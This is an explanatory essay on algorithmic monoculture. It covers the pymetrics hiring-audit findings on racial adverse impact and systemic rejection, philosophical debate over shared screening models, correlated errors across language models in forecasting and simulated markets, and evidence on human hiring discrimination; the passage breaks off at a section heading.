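Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black people. If Black applicants had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, who were far more numerous, the figure is 29,320. Few positions had adverse impact on women (1.75%) or men (0.1%).

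Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial gaps. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out in the average.

Pooling can also hide a gap by diluting it. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of ten positions. At nine of them, a model recommends 58 white and 56 Black applicants. At the tenth, it recommends 58 white and only 35 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. The pooled rates are 58% and 53.9%, a ratio of 0.93. Dilution probably explains much of the pymetrics result. If gaps in opposite directions were mainly cancelling out, more than four positions should have had adverse impact on white applicants.

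New York City requires employers to have their AI hiring tools audited for bias, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could pass such an audit even if its models had adverse impact at a tenth of the positions where they were used.

The study does not establish what caused the disparities. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she notes that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She adds that the employees used as positive examples were probably not very diverse.

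Stanford HAI's summary describes the tools as increasing racial bias, but the study can't show an increase because it did not compare the models' results with the decisions the same employers would have made without them. The models may have reproduced a bias already present in the employers' workforces, enlarged it or created a new one.

### Rejection by every employer

Most people in the data (84%) made only one application. The remaining people, roughly half a million, made at least two, so the researchers could measure how often people were rejected from every position they applied to, which they call systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 20 people.

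Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied by chance, even if the models' decisions were unrelated. To estimate how many, the researchers used each position's rejection rate. If someone applied to three positions that rejected 80%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the chance of three independent rejections would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. Averaging these chances over everyone who made the same number of applications gives a baseline for the share of them expected to be rejected everywhere.

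The average rejection rate would give the wrong baseline. Suppose half of all applicants apply to two jobs that each reject 80% of people, and the other half apply to two jobs that each reject 20%. If the employers decide independently, 64% of the first half and 4% of the second will be rejected twice, or 34% overall. Squaring the average rejection rate of 50% gives only 25%. A researcher who used that figure would blame the shared vendor for rejections that happened because some jobs were harder to get.

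The rate of systemic rejection at pymetrics was higher than even the correct baseline, regardless of the number of applications, and the difference was far too large to be explained by chance.

In a few cases, the reason was that two employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models scored the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for any other application in that period. Someone who played badly because of a migraine could therefore be assessed on that result by other employers for most of a year.

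However, models are sometimes right to agree. Competent recruiters who had never met would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so any useful screening should produce more systemic rejection than the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections matched the baseline in an audit that sent 83,000 invented applications to large US employers, but those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics data show that outcomes were linked across employers, but the researchers could not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so it is unclear how many of the people shut out were good candidates.

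### Would applying to more jobs help?

A person might be rejected by every employer they try because they applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, or about 11% of them.

Nobody can apply for every job in every industry and country, so the researchers tried a more realistic version in which people applied only to jobs whose screening models were connected to those they had actually faced. Two models counted as connected if at least one applicant had been screened by both. This gave each person an average of 145 models, compared with the 1.23 they had actually faced.

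People who applied to a random selection of these models needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models had made independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. Getting an interview would take even more applications, because a recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a human recruiter.

The study has other limits. Its data end in 2022, and tools that use language models to read CVs may behave differently from models that score games. The data also lack the race of about 60% of applicants. The researchers had to leave out many positions as a result, and they expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, but they can't be sure that the applicants who stated their race were typical. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study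 of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Creel's argument from fairness

Systemic rejection is a less familiar harm than adverse impact on a racial group, because the people it affects may have nothing in common except that a model scores them badly. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the pymetrics study, has argued that it can still be unfair to them.

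*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) begins with the claim that a single employer who rejects someone for a silly reason usually does that person no wrong. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is a poor way to find good staff, so it harms the manager's own interests, but applicants have no general right that employers pursue their own interests efficiently. The manager would wrong applicants by breaking a promise about how the selection would work, or by rejecting them because of their race, but not because the rule was silly.

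But if every employer adopts the same rule, people without purple shoelaces are excluded from work in general, and that harm is serious enough to require a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, because it doesn't even help the employers. A rule that does help them may still be unjustified if that is the only thing in its favour.

A model can easily learn an arbitrary rule. Creel and Hellman imagine training data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be bad employees. A model trained on that data might reject every later applicant from Williams. Breaking up the vendor's monopoly might not solve the problem, because rival models trained on the same data could learn the same rule.

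One proposed remedy is for employers to choose among models at random. Several models are often equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose ten people in a large pool are qualified for a job. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan will never be considered. If each employer instead picks one of the two at random, he has an even chance of being found each time. After five applications, the chance that every employer has missed him is 1 in 32, and the same is true of Alice. The employers lose no accuracy, since each model misses one qualified person.

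Creel has since developed the argument in an unpublished paper, which Hedden and Raghavan describe. It draws on contractualism, the moral theory that a system is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. She argues that people shut out by a shared model could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to other people.

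### A fixed number of jobs

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan reply that a shared model doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be jobless whether the employers use one model or 90. A candidate rejected by one employer may still get a job with another. If the first employer hires the top candidate on a shared list, the second will hire the runner-up.

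They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms. Each firm hires one person, and Firm 1 chooses first. Nobody knows anything about the rankings in advance, so every order is equally likely.

If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders. C is jobless only when ranked last, which happens in two of them.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is jobless if Firm 1 hires someone else and Firm 2 then prefers the other remaining candidate. Firm 1 puts A or B first in four of its six possible rankings. Whichever it hires, Firm 2 ranks C below the other in three of its six. C is therefore jobless in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs.

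| How the firms rank candidates | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that leave C jobless | C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking | 6 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| A separate ranking at each firm | 36 | 12 | 1 in 3 |

C can even end up jobless without being either firm's last choice. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B. If both firms used the same ranking, the second-ranked candidate would always get a job.

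This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment, but it depends on employers moving down the list until they fill every vacancy. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that firms with a shared ranking might instead all pursue the same few people, so that some searches fail. More importantly, even if the number of jobs stays the same, the people who get them may differ.

### Which groups lose the jobs

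A shared model is not necessarily more dangerous for minorities than separate models. One model is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are, but Hedden and Raghavan show that a group's members can all be left jobless without every model ranking them last. If every available model puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be shut out. But if no model is that biased, only separate models could shut out a whole group, which they might do by accident.

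However, a group can suffer a great deal without losing every job. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally able women compete for 100 jobs, and a shared model tilts the results so that men get 60. Any system would leave 100 people jobless, but under this one 60 of them are women. If the employers used separate models, some tilted towards men and others towards women, the jobs might divide about evenly. Separate models would not help if they had all learned the same prejudice.

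The reply therefore doesn't weaken the pymetrics findings on race. It suggests that the effect of monoculture on a group depends on whether employers' biases would otherwise differ. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared model might make discrimination easier to detect and correct, because its rankings directly determine who is hired. The pymetrics study partly supports them, since it could not have been done unless one company held the records of 156 employers. But the same company's pooled analysis had missed the problem.

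### Who gets human consideration

The two sides also measure exclusion differently. Creel looks at whose application reaches a human recruiter, while Hedden and Raghavan look at who gets a job in an imaginary market where models rank everyone and make the whole decision.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Two employers receive applications from the same 1,000 people. Each employer's model recommends half of them, and recruiters then hire 20 people from those recommended. If the employers share a model, 500 people never reach a recruiter at either company, compared with 250 if they use models that make independent decisions. In either case, 40 people get jobs.

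The number of people considered can change because the model's threshold, such as the 0.5 used at pymetrics, does not depend on the number of jobs. An applicant who scored 0.45 there did not move up when stronger candidates took jobs elsewhere, unlike the runner-up in Hedden and Raghavan's market, who does.

Whether this matters depends on what human consideration is worth to people who don't get the job. Hedden and Raghavan grant that an interview can bring practice and confidence, but they think passing a screen usually does little for someone who never hears about it. They also reject Creel's idea that people who are screened out never had a chance. They point out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

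The comparison works less well for an applicant whose game results were fixed before she applied. A team can improve during the season, but she can't replay the games for 330 days. A recruiter who considers an applicant can also notice something the model has missed. If every employer screens out the same able person, no recruiter can correct the mistake.

### Decisions without a fixed number of places

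Hedden and Raghavan expect their argument to carry over to university admissions and, roughly, to lending, since universities have limited places and banks have limited money. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The argument would not apply to a welfare programme that must pay everyone who meets its conditions, because when it wrongly refuses a claimant, nobody else receives the benefit instead.

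Suppose a family is eligible for help from three programmes, and each uses a model that leads it to wrongly refuse 5% of eligible families. If the models' errors are independent, all three programmes will refuse about one eligible family in 8,000. If the programmes apply the same model in the same way to the same records, all three will refuse the same one in 20. In this example, sharing a model leaves more people with nothing, even though each programme is as accurate as before.

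### Repeated rejection and the case for chance

Another worry is that a shared model will leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good model responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings should change. They also show that separate models can keep excluding the same person. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B will be jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B will be jobless again.

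Real screening may be less responsive to changes in an applicant than the model they have in mind. The games at pymetrics measured general traits, which a new qualification might not affect. Someone without a job also has no recent performance to show, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment itself makes employers less likely to offer an interview. An early run of rejections could then help cause later ones.

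Hedden and Raghavan are also sceptical that fairness requires giving more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates usually don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified. They add that even if chances ought to match merit, giving everyone a middling chance could be further from that ideal than choosing the best candidate. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

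This doesn't answer Creel and Hellman's example, in which Juan and Alice are equally qualified and equally accurate models disagree about them. Juan and Alice have equal claims, so Broome's principle supports giving both a chance. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that a shared model could include some randomness. Employers could therefore keep a common vendor and still avoid rejecting the same person every time, which narrows the practical disagreement.

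Randomness would also help employers find out whether their screening works. In Smith's interview, Bana advises them to let a random subset of applicants past the model and see how they fare. As with exploration in the hiring game, employers would spend some time on weak candidates, but they would get evidence about people the model would have rejected.

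## Can institutions that rely on similar models all be wrong together?

Agreement is strong evidence only if the people or models that agree could have made different mistakes. When their errors are correlated, they tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction, so one mistake can become a collective error. If five employers reject the same applicant, their agreement looks like evidence that she is unsuitable, even if they all made the same mistake. Similarly, a ministry that gets the same forecast from several advisers will probably trust it more, even if their errors are correlated.

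### Why groups need different errors

Suppose three caseworkers assess the same disability claim. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one caseworker's mistake does not make another's more likely. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such caseworkers, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

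If all three always follow the same model, and the model is right 70% of the time, they are right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 70% of the time, so the second and third opinions do not make it more accurate.

The Condorcet jury theorem generalises the first case. If every member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The theorem also works in reverse. If most caseworkers misunderstand an illness, so that each is right about it only 40% of the time, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time, and a larger group will do even worse.

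### How many judges a group is worth

Real judges are rarely fully independent or identical. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they rise and fall in step. We can use *r* to calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to.

Suppose *N* judges each estimate a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Their errors average zero, and each judge's errors have the same variance, *σ*², which measures how widely they scatter. The variance of the group's average has two parts. Each of the *N* judges contributes *σ*², and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of judges contributes *rσ*², because their errors partly coincide. Dividing by *N*² gives

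[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rσ*²] / *N*² = *σ*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] / *N*

The average of *M* independent judges has a variance of *σ*²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of judges is *N* when *r* is 0 and one when *r* is 1. For any correlation in between, it cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges join.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Limit for any number |
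|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula covers only the scatter in the judges' errors. If every judge overestimates the risk for borrowers from one district by ten points, the average will also be ten points too high, no matter how many judges there are. The formula also assumes that the judges are equally accurate. When one is much better than the others, following that judge may be wiser than taking an average.

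### Models often choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. To avoid counting agreement on easy questions, they compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong.

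On one leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so if two models both got a question wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An institution that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get less of a second opinion than it expects. Some links between models are hard to see from outside. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

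Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so a more accurate model may agree with others partly because it has ruled out the implausible options.

Correlated errors also make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company as the grader. If a welfare office used a second model to review the first one's benefit refusals, the second could miss errors for the same reason.

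The researchers then simulated hiring by having 20 models score real CVs against job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

Like the field data on applicants whom several employers rejected, this figure shows that decisions were linked, but not how many were mistaken. All the firms in a simulated market were filling the same kind of job, so 20 perfect recruiters would all have rejected the same 75% of applicants.

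Another simulation comes closer to measuring mistakes, because the researchers rated some of the applicants by hand and each firm could hire only one person. Among the markets that used models, the best applicants were least likely to find work when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each firm used one of five recent models from different companies, even though recent models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. In this simulation, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The human ratings were subjective, but the result is a reason not to choose a worse model just because it is different.

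### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Forecasting is a useful test because predictions can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. The models come from three different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Each model also overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

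By the formula above, three forecasters with this correlation are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of such models. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research in which the errors of human forecasters had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But his measure, which subtracts the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") from the forecast, can make forecasters look more alike than they are. For example, two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has a blind spot. Part of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted. A fair comparison would need the errors of individual people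 on the same 568 questions.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with its forecasts on the same questions from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had shifted slightly towards what the models would predict, but they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when more information comes out. After accounting for this, Spiro could not detect any influence from the models.

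This result is weak evidence that there was no influence. If the true effect were as large as Spiro's estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and had little reason to defer to AI. Their combined forecasts scored 0.084 (lower is better), against 0.161 for the best of the three models. A manager without a forecasting record might defer much more readily.

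A third comparison suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters and the models overestimated the likelihood of events most in the same fields, especially technology. Spiro concludes that AI may entrench errors people already make, because a forecaster who consults a model gets the same mistake back. But this comparison covers only five fields, so the pattern could easily be chance.

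### Ten agents worth about 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether many copies of one model can stand in for a crowd, using a simulated prediction market. In such a market, traders buy shares in the answer they think is right, and the price reflects their combined opinion. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and they bet on which of two answers to a question was correct.

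The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market with ten agents was right about 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents also did no better than a single agent.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to give the answers that raters prefer. They compared models before and after this stage. In a small model called Tulu 3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a much larger version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer who skipped this stage to preserve variety could end up with a less accurate forecaster.

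Using models from different families lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped almost as much and did not make the market less accurate.

The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably made the agents wrong together more often than they would be on ordinary questions. The agents also had no private information to trade on. In a real market, one trader may have read a court filing that the others missed, and copies of a model could also have different information if each read a different source.

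### Newer forecasting bots

The models in these studies are well behind today's. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it compares the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar progress on another test.

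Better models make fewer errors, so institutions have fewer to share. But Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, and a team's score doesn't show whether its members fail on the same questions. Spiro did not find that bots influenced people, but this may not hold for newer models, because people have more reason to defer to a bot that forecasts as well as a professional.

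The tournaments also show the limits of adding more forecasters. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although chance could explain the difference. Much larger teams did clearly worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, because most of them were weaker than the top ten. To improve a team, a new bot has to be accurate and make different errors from the others. One developer, whose bot came eleventh in spring, included the model Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

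### How a better shared model can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can be harmful even when the model is more accurate than the judgements it replaces and nothing unusual makes it fail.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Each firm can rely on its own recruiters, who make independent errors, or on a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

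An invented example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, one excellent and two equally poor. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%, so it is more accurate than the recruiters.

If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job unless it ranks her last, so her chance is 85%. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiters make their own judgement between her and the remaining poor candidate. They prefer her 70% of the time. This is the 60% when they rank her first, plus half of the 20% when they rank her second, because half the time the candidate they ranked above her has already been hired. Her chance of a job is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

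But neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiters. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

| The firm uses | Its rival uses recruiters | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 44% | 42.25% |
| The algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each chooses to use it.

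Their theorem depends on two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. This is why the firm that chooses second gains from an independent ranking. The other condition is that this firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, since a weaker rival is more likely to leave a good candidate available.

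When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off. The danger comes from a shared algorithm that is only slightly better than the separate judgements it replaces. If the one in the example were much better, and ranked the excellent candidate last only 5% of the time, she would get a job 95% of the time and the firms would be right to share it.

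The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests that this is typical. Economists measure such losses with the "price of anarchy", which is the best possible total result divided by the total result when everyone acts in their own interest. Hedden and Raghavan describe a proof that this ratio is at most two, and usually much lower, for firms choosing among ranking methods. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives a bound for this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

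These results are less reassuring for public institutions. Even with a ratio of two, half of the possible value can be lost. The argument also depends on firms being free to seek other information, which they will do if it helps them find good people their rivals have overlooked. A benefits office that has to use the ministry's model can't do this, and it earns nothing by finding claimants that other offices have wrongly refused. Total welfare also doesn't show who bears the loss.

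### Whether one combined model can replace many

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work, but they take the objection about information more seriously. They accept that many separate models can do better than one shared model of the same quality, because each adds its own evidence. However, they give several reasons not to overstate this advantage.

Separate judgements are not really independent, because recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and different models learn from overlapping data. The more correlated their errors already are, the less an employer loses by replacing its own judgement with a shared model. The findings of Kim and colleagues support this point, but correlated errors also mean that competition between vendors offers less protection than it seems to.

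Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single model can contain the knowledge of many if it is an ensemble, which combines several models into one, for instance by averaging their scores. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate's quality. Hiring was worst when all firms shared one ordinary estimate and better when each used its own. It was slightly better still when all firms shared the average of all the firms' estimates, because every decision then drew on all the information in the market.

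In this simulation, the errors averaged out because they were independent. Averaging models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would help little, since three of them would reduce error only about as much as 1.2 independent models. Averaging also can't remove a prejudice that all the models share.

A shared model can also stop institutions from learning. In the earlier example of the Tufa and the Aima, a manager who always hired from the group with the better record had a 9% chance of permanently excluding the Aima after one early failure. If three employers pool their records and follow the same rule, there is a 9% chance that all three will exclude the Aima. If they keep separate records, the chance that all three do so is 0.09³, or about one in 1,400. At least one employer will nearly always remain open to hiring Aima doctors, and the others could discover their mistake from its experience.

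Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They proved that when people always choose the option with the best record, a society with one shared record is more likely than one with several separate records to misjudge, in the long run, which of two options is better. Hiring differs because two firms can't employ the same person, which forces some firms to try candidates further down a shared list. Yet when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, separate models still did better than an ordinary shared one.

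An ensemble that started with all the firms' information made the best hires, and it produced about as much knowledge about which candidates were good as the separate models did. Hedden and Raghavan add that large online platforms already experiment with options that look less promising, and that a shared model can learn enough if some users ignore its advice. A court or welfare office might find it harder to justify experimenting on the people it judges.

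They are less sure that anyone would build such an ensemble. One vendor may give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media profiles. Doing both for every candidate costs money and may add little to what either method finds alone. To capture the judgement of human recruiters, the builder would have to keep asking them for their opinions, which defeats much of the purpose of an automated system. Rival vendors would also have to share data that they sell.

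### Training models to fail on different people

A cheaper option would be to train several models to make different mistakes, using the data an institution already has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically when one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person.

Ideally, each model would train on a separate dataset. If each had a 20% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, three models would all misjudge her with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. But this takes three times as much data.

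One dataset can do as well if each model's 20% chance of failure comes from randomness in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. A developer can then train three models on the same data and again get a 0.8% chance that all three fail. If the 20% comes from the data instead, because one in five possible datasets would mislead any model about her, training again on the same data doesn't help, and the chance that all three fail stays at 20%.

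Cohen and colleagues proved that repeated training works for replicable methods, which nearly always produce the same model when given the same random settings, even from a different sample of data. The result therefore depends mostly on the random settings, which a developer can change without collecting more data. For people whom a single run usually judges correctly, the chance that every model misjudges them then falls rapidly as the number of models grows.

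They also proved that more data is sometimes necessary. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 comes from an unusual background that is a sign of ability, and a vendor trains its models on 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37% chance that nobody from that background is in the data. If that happens, all the models may reject such applicants, however many times the vendor retrains them on that data, and this will barely reduce their overall accuracy. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%.

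These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how well the methods would work in a real hiring or benefits system. The harder limitation is that the proofs measure error against a correct answer and assume the training examples are labelled with it. If the labels instead record the decisions of prejudiced recruiters, models trained this way may make different accidental errors but still reproduce the same prejudice.

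## Are AI decisions more prejudiced than the human decisions they replace?

We can tell whether AI makes hiring more prejudiced only if we know how prejudiced hiring was before. Most tests of AI tools, including the pymetrics study of adverse impact, don't measure the earlier prejudice.

### What employers do without AI

The best measurement of hiring discrimination at large US companies comes from Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies and recorded which applicants the companies contacted. As *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) explains, they sampled 125 entry-level vacancies from each company, each in a different county, and assigned names, education and work history at random. They counted a name as racially distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of one race.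 Because the names were assigned at random, applicants with Black names were on average as well qualified as the others.

A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of being contacted by an employer by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well overall, but the gap between them also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* adds that belonging to an LGBTQ+ club or using gender-neutral pronouns made no detectable difference.

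The audit covers only employers' first response to applications for entry-level jobs. Still, it shows that the human decisions AI would replace are more prejudiced at some companies than at others. If all 108 companies adopted a model that favoured white names by one point, the average gap would roughly halve. Black applicants to the companies that discriminate most would gain, but a company that had treated everyone alike would start to discriminate.

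### The case for algorithms

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the optimistic case for algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who turns down a woman for a job can nearly always give a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't rerun the manager's decision with a man's name on the application, but can do this thousands of times with an algorithm, and can also inspect its training data and the outcome its designers chose to predict. An algorithm is also more consistent than a person, whose judgement may depend on mood or on who applied just before.

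Mullainathan also argued, in a 2019 newspaper essay, that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He compared two of his own studies. In the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The experiment took months and gave employers no obvious way to change how their staff thought. In the second, he and his colleagues found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm by analysing records, then built a prototype that corrected the bias. Human habits do seem slow to change. When the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and colleagues pooled US field experiments going back to 1989, they found no decline in hiring discrimination against Black applicants.

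The argument depends on access to the algorithm, because outsiders cannot test one that its owner keeps secret. Kleinberg and his co-authors therefore want the law to make companies keep the relevant records and let investigators examine them.

The best-known evidence for this position is a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues. New York City judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

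Such an algorithm is hard to compare with judges because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court. The researchers got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The algorithm can "jail" the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. This leaves 80 people whose behaviour is on record, and the researchers can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

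The judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

Without further instructions, the algorithm would have jailed about as large a proportion of Black and Hispanic people as the judges did. But when the researchers required it to jail every racial group at the same rate, it would still have reduced missed court dates by about 23%. No one could know in advance how judges would apply such a rule.

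This algorithm also had an advantage over many hiring models because it was trained to predict whether people would come to court. A model trained on recruiters' invitations learns to imitate the people it might replace. The bail result also came from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision and no judge could overrule it.

### Average gaps in recent audits

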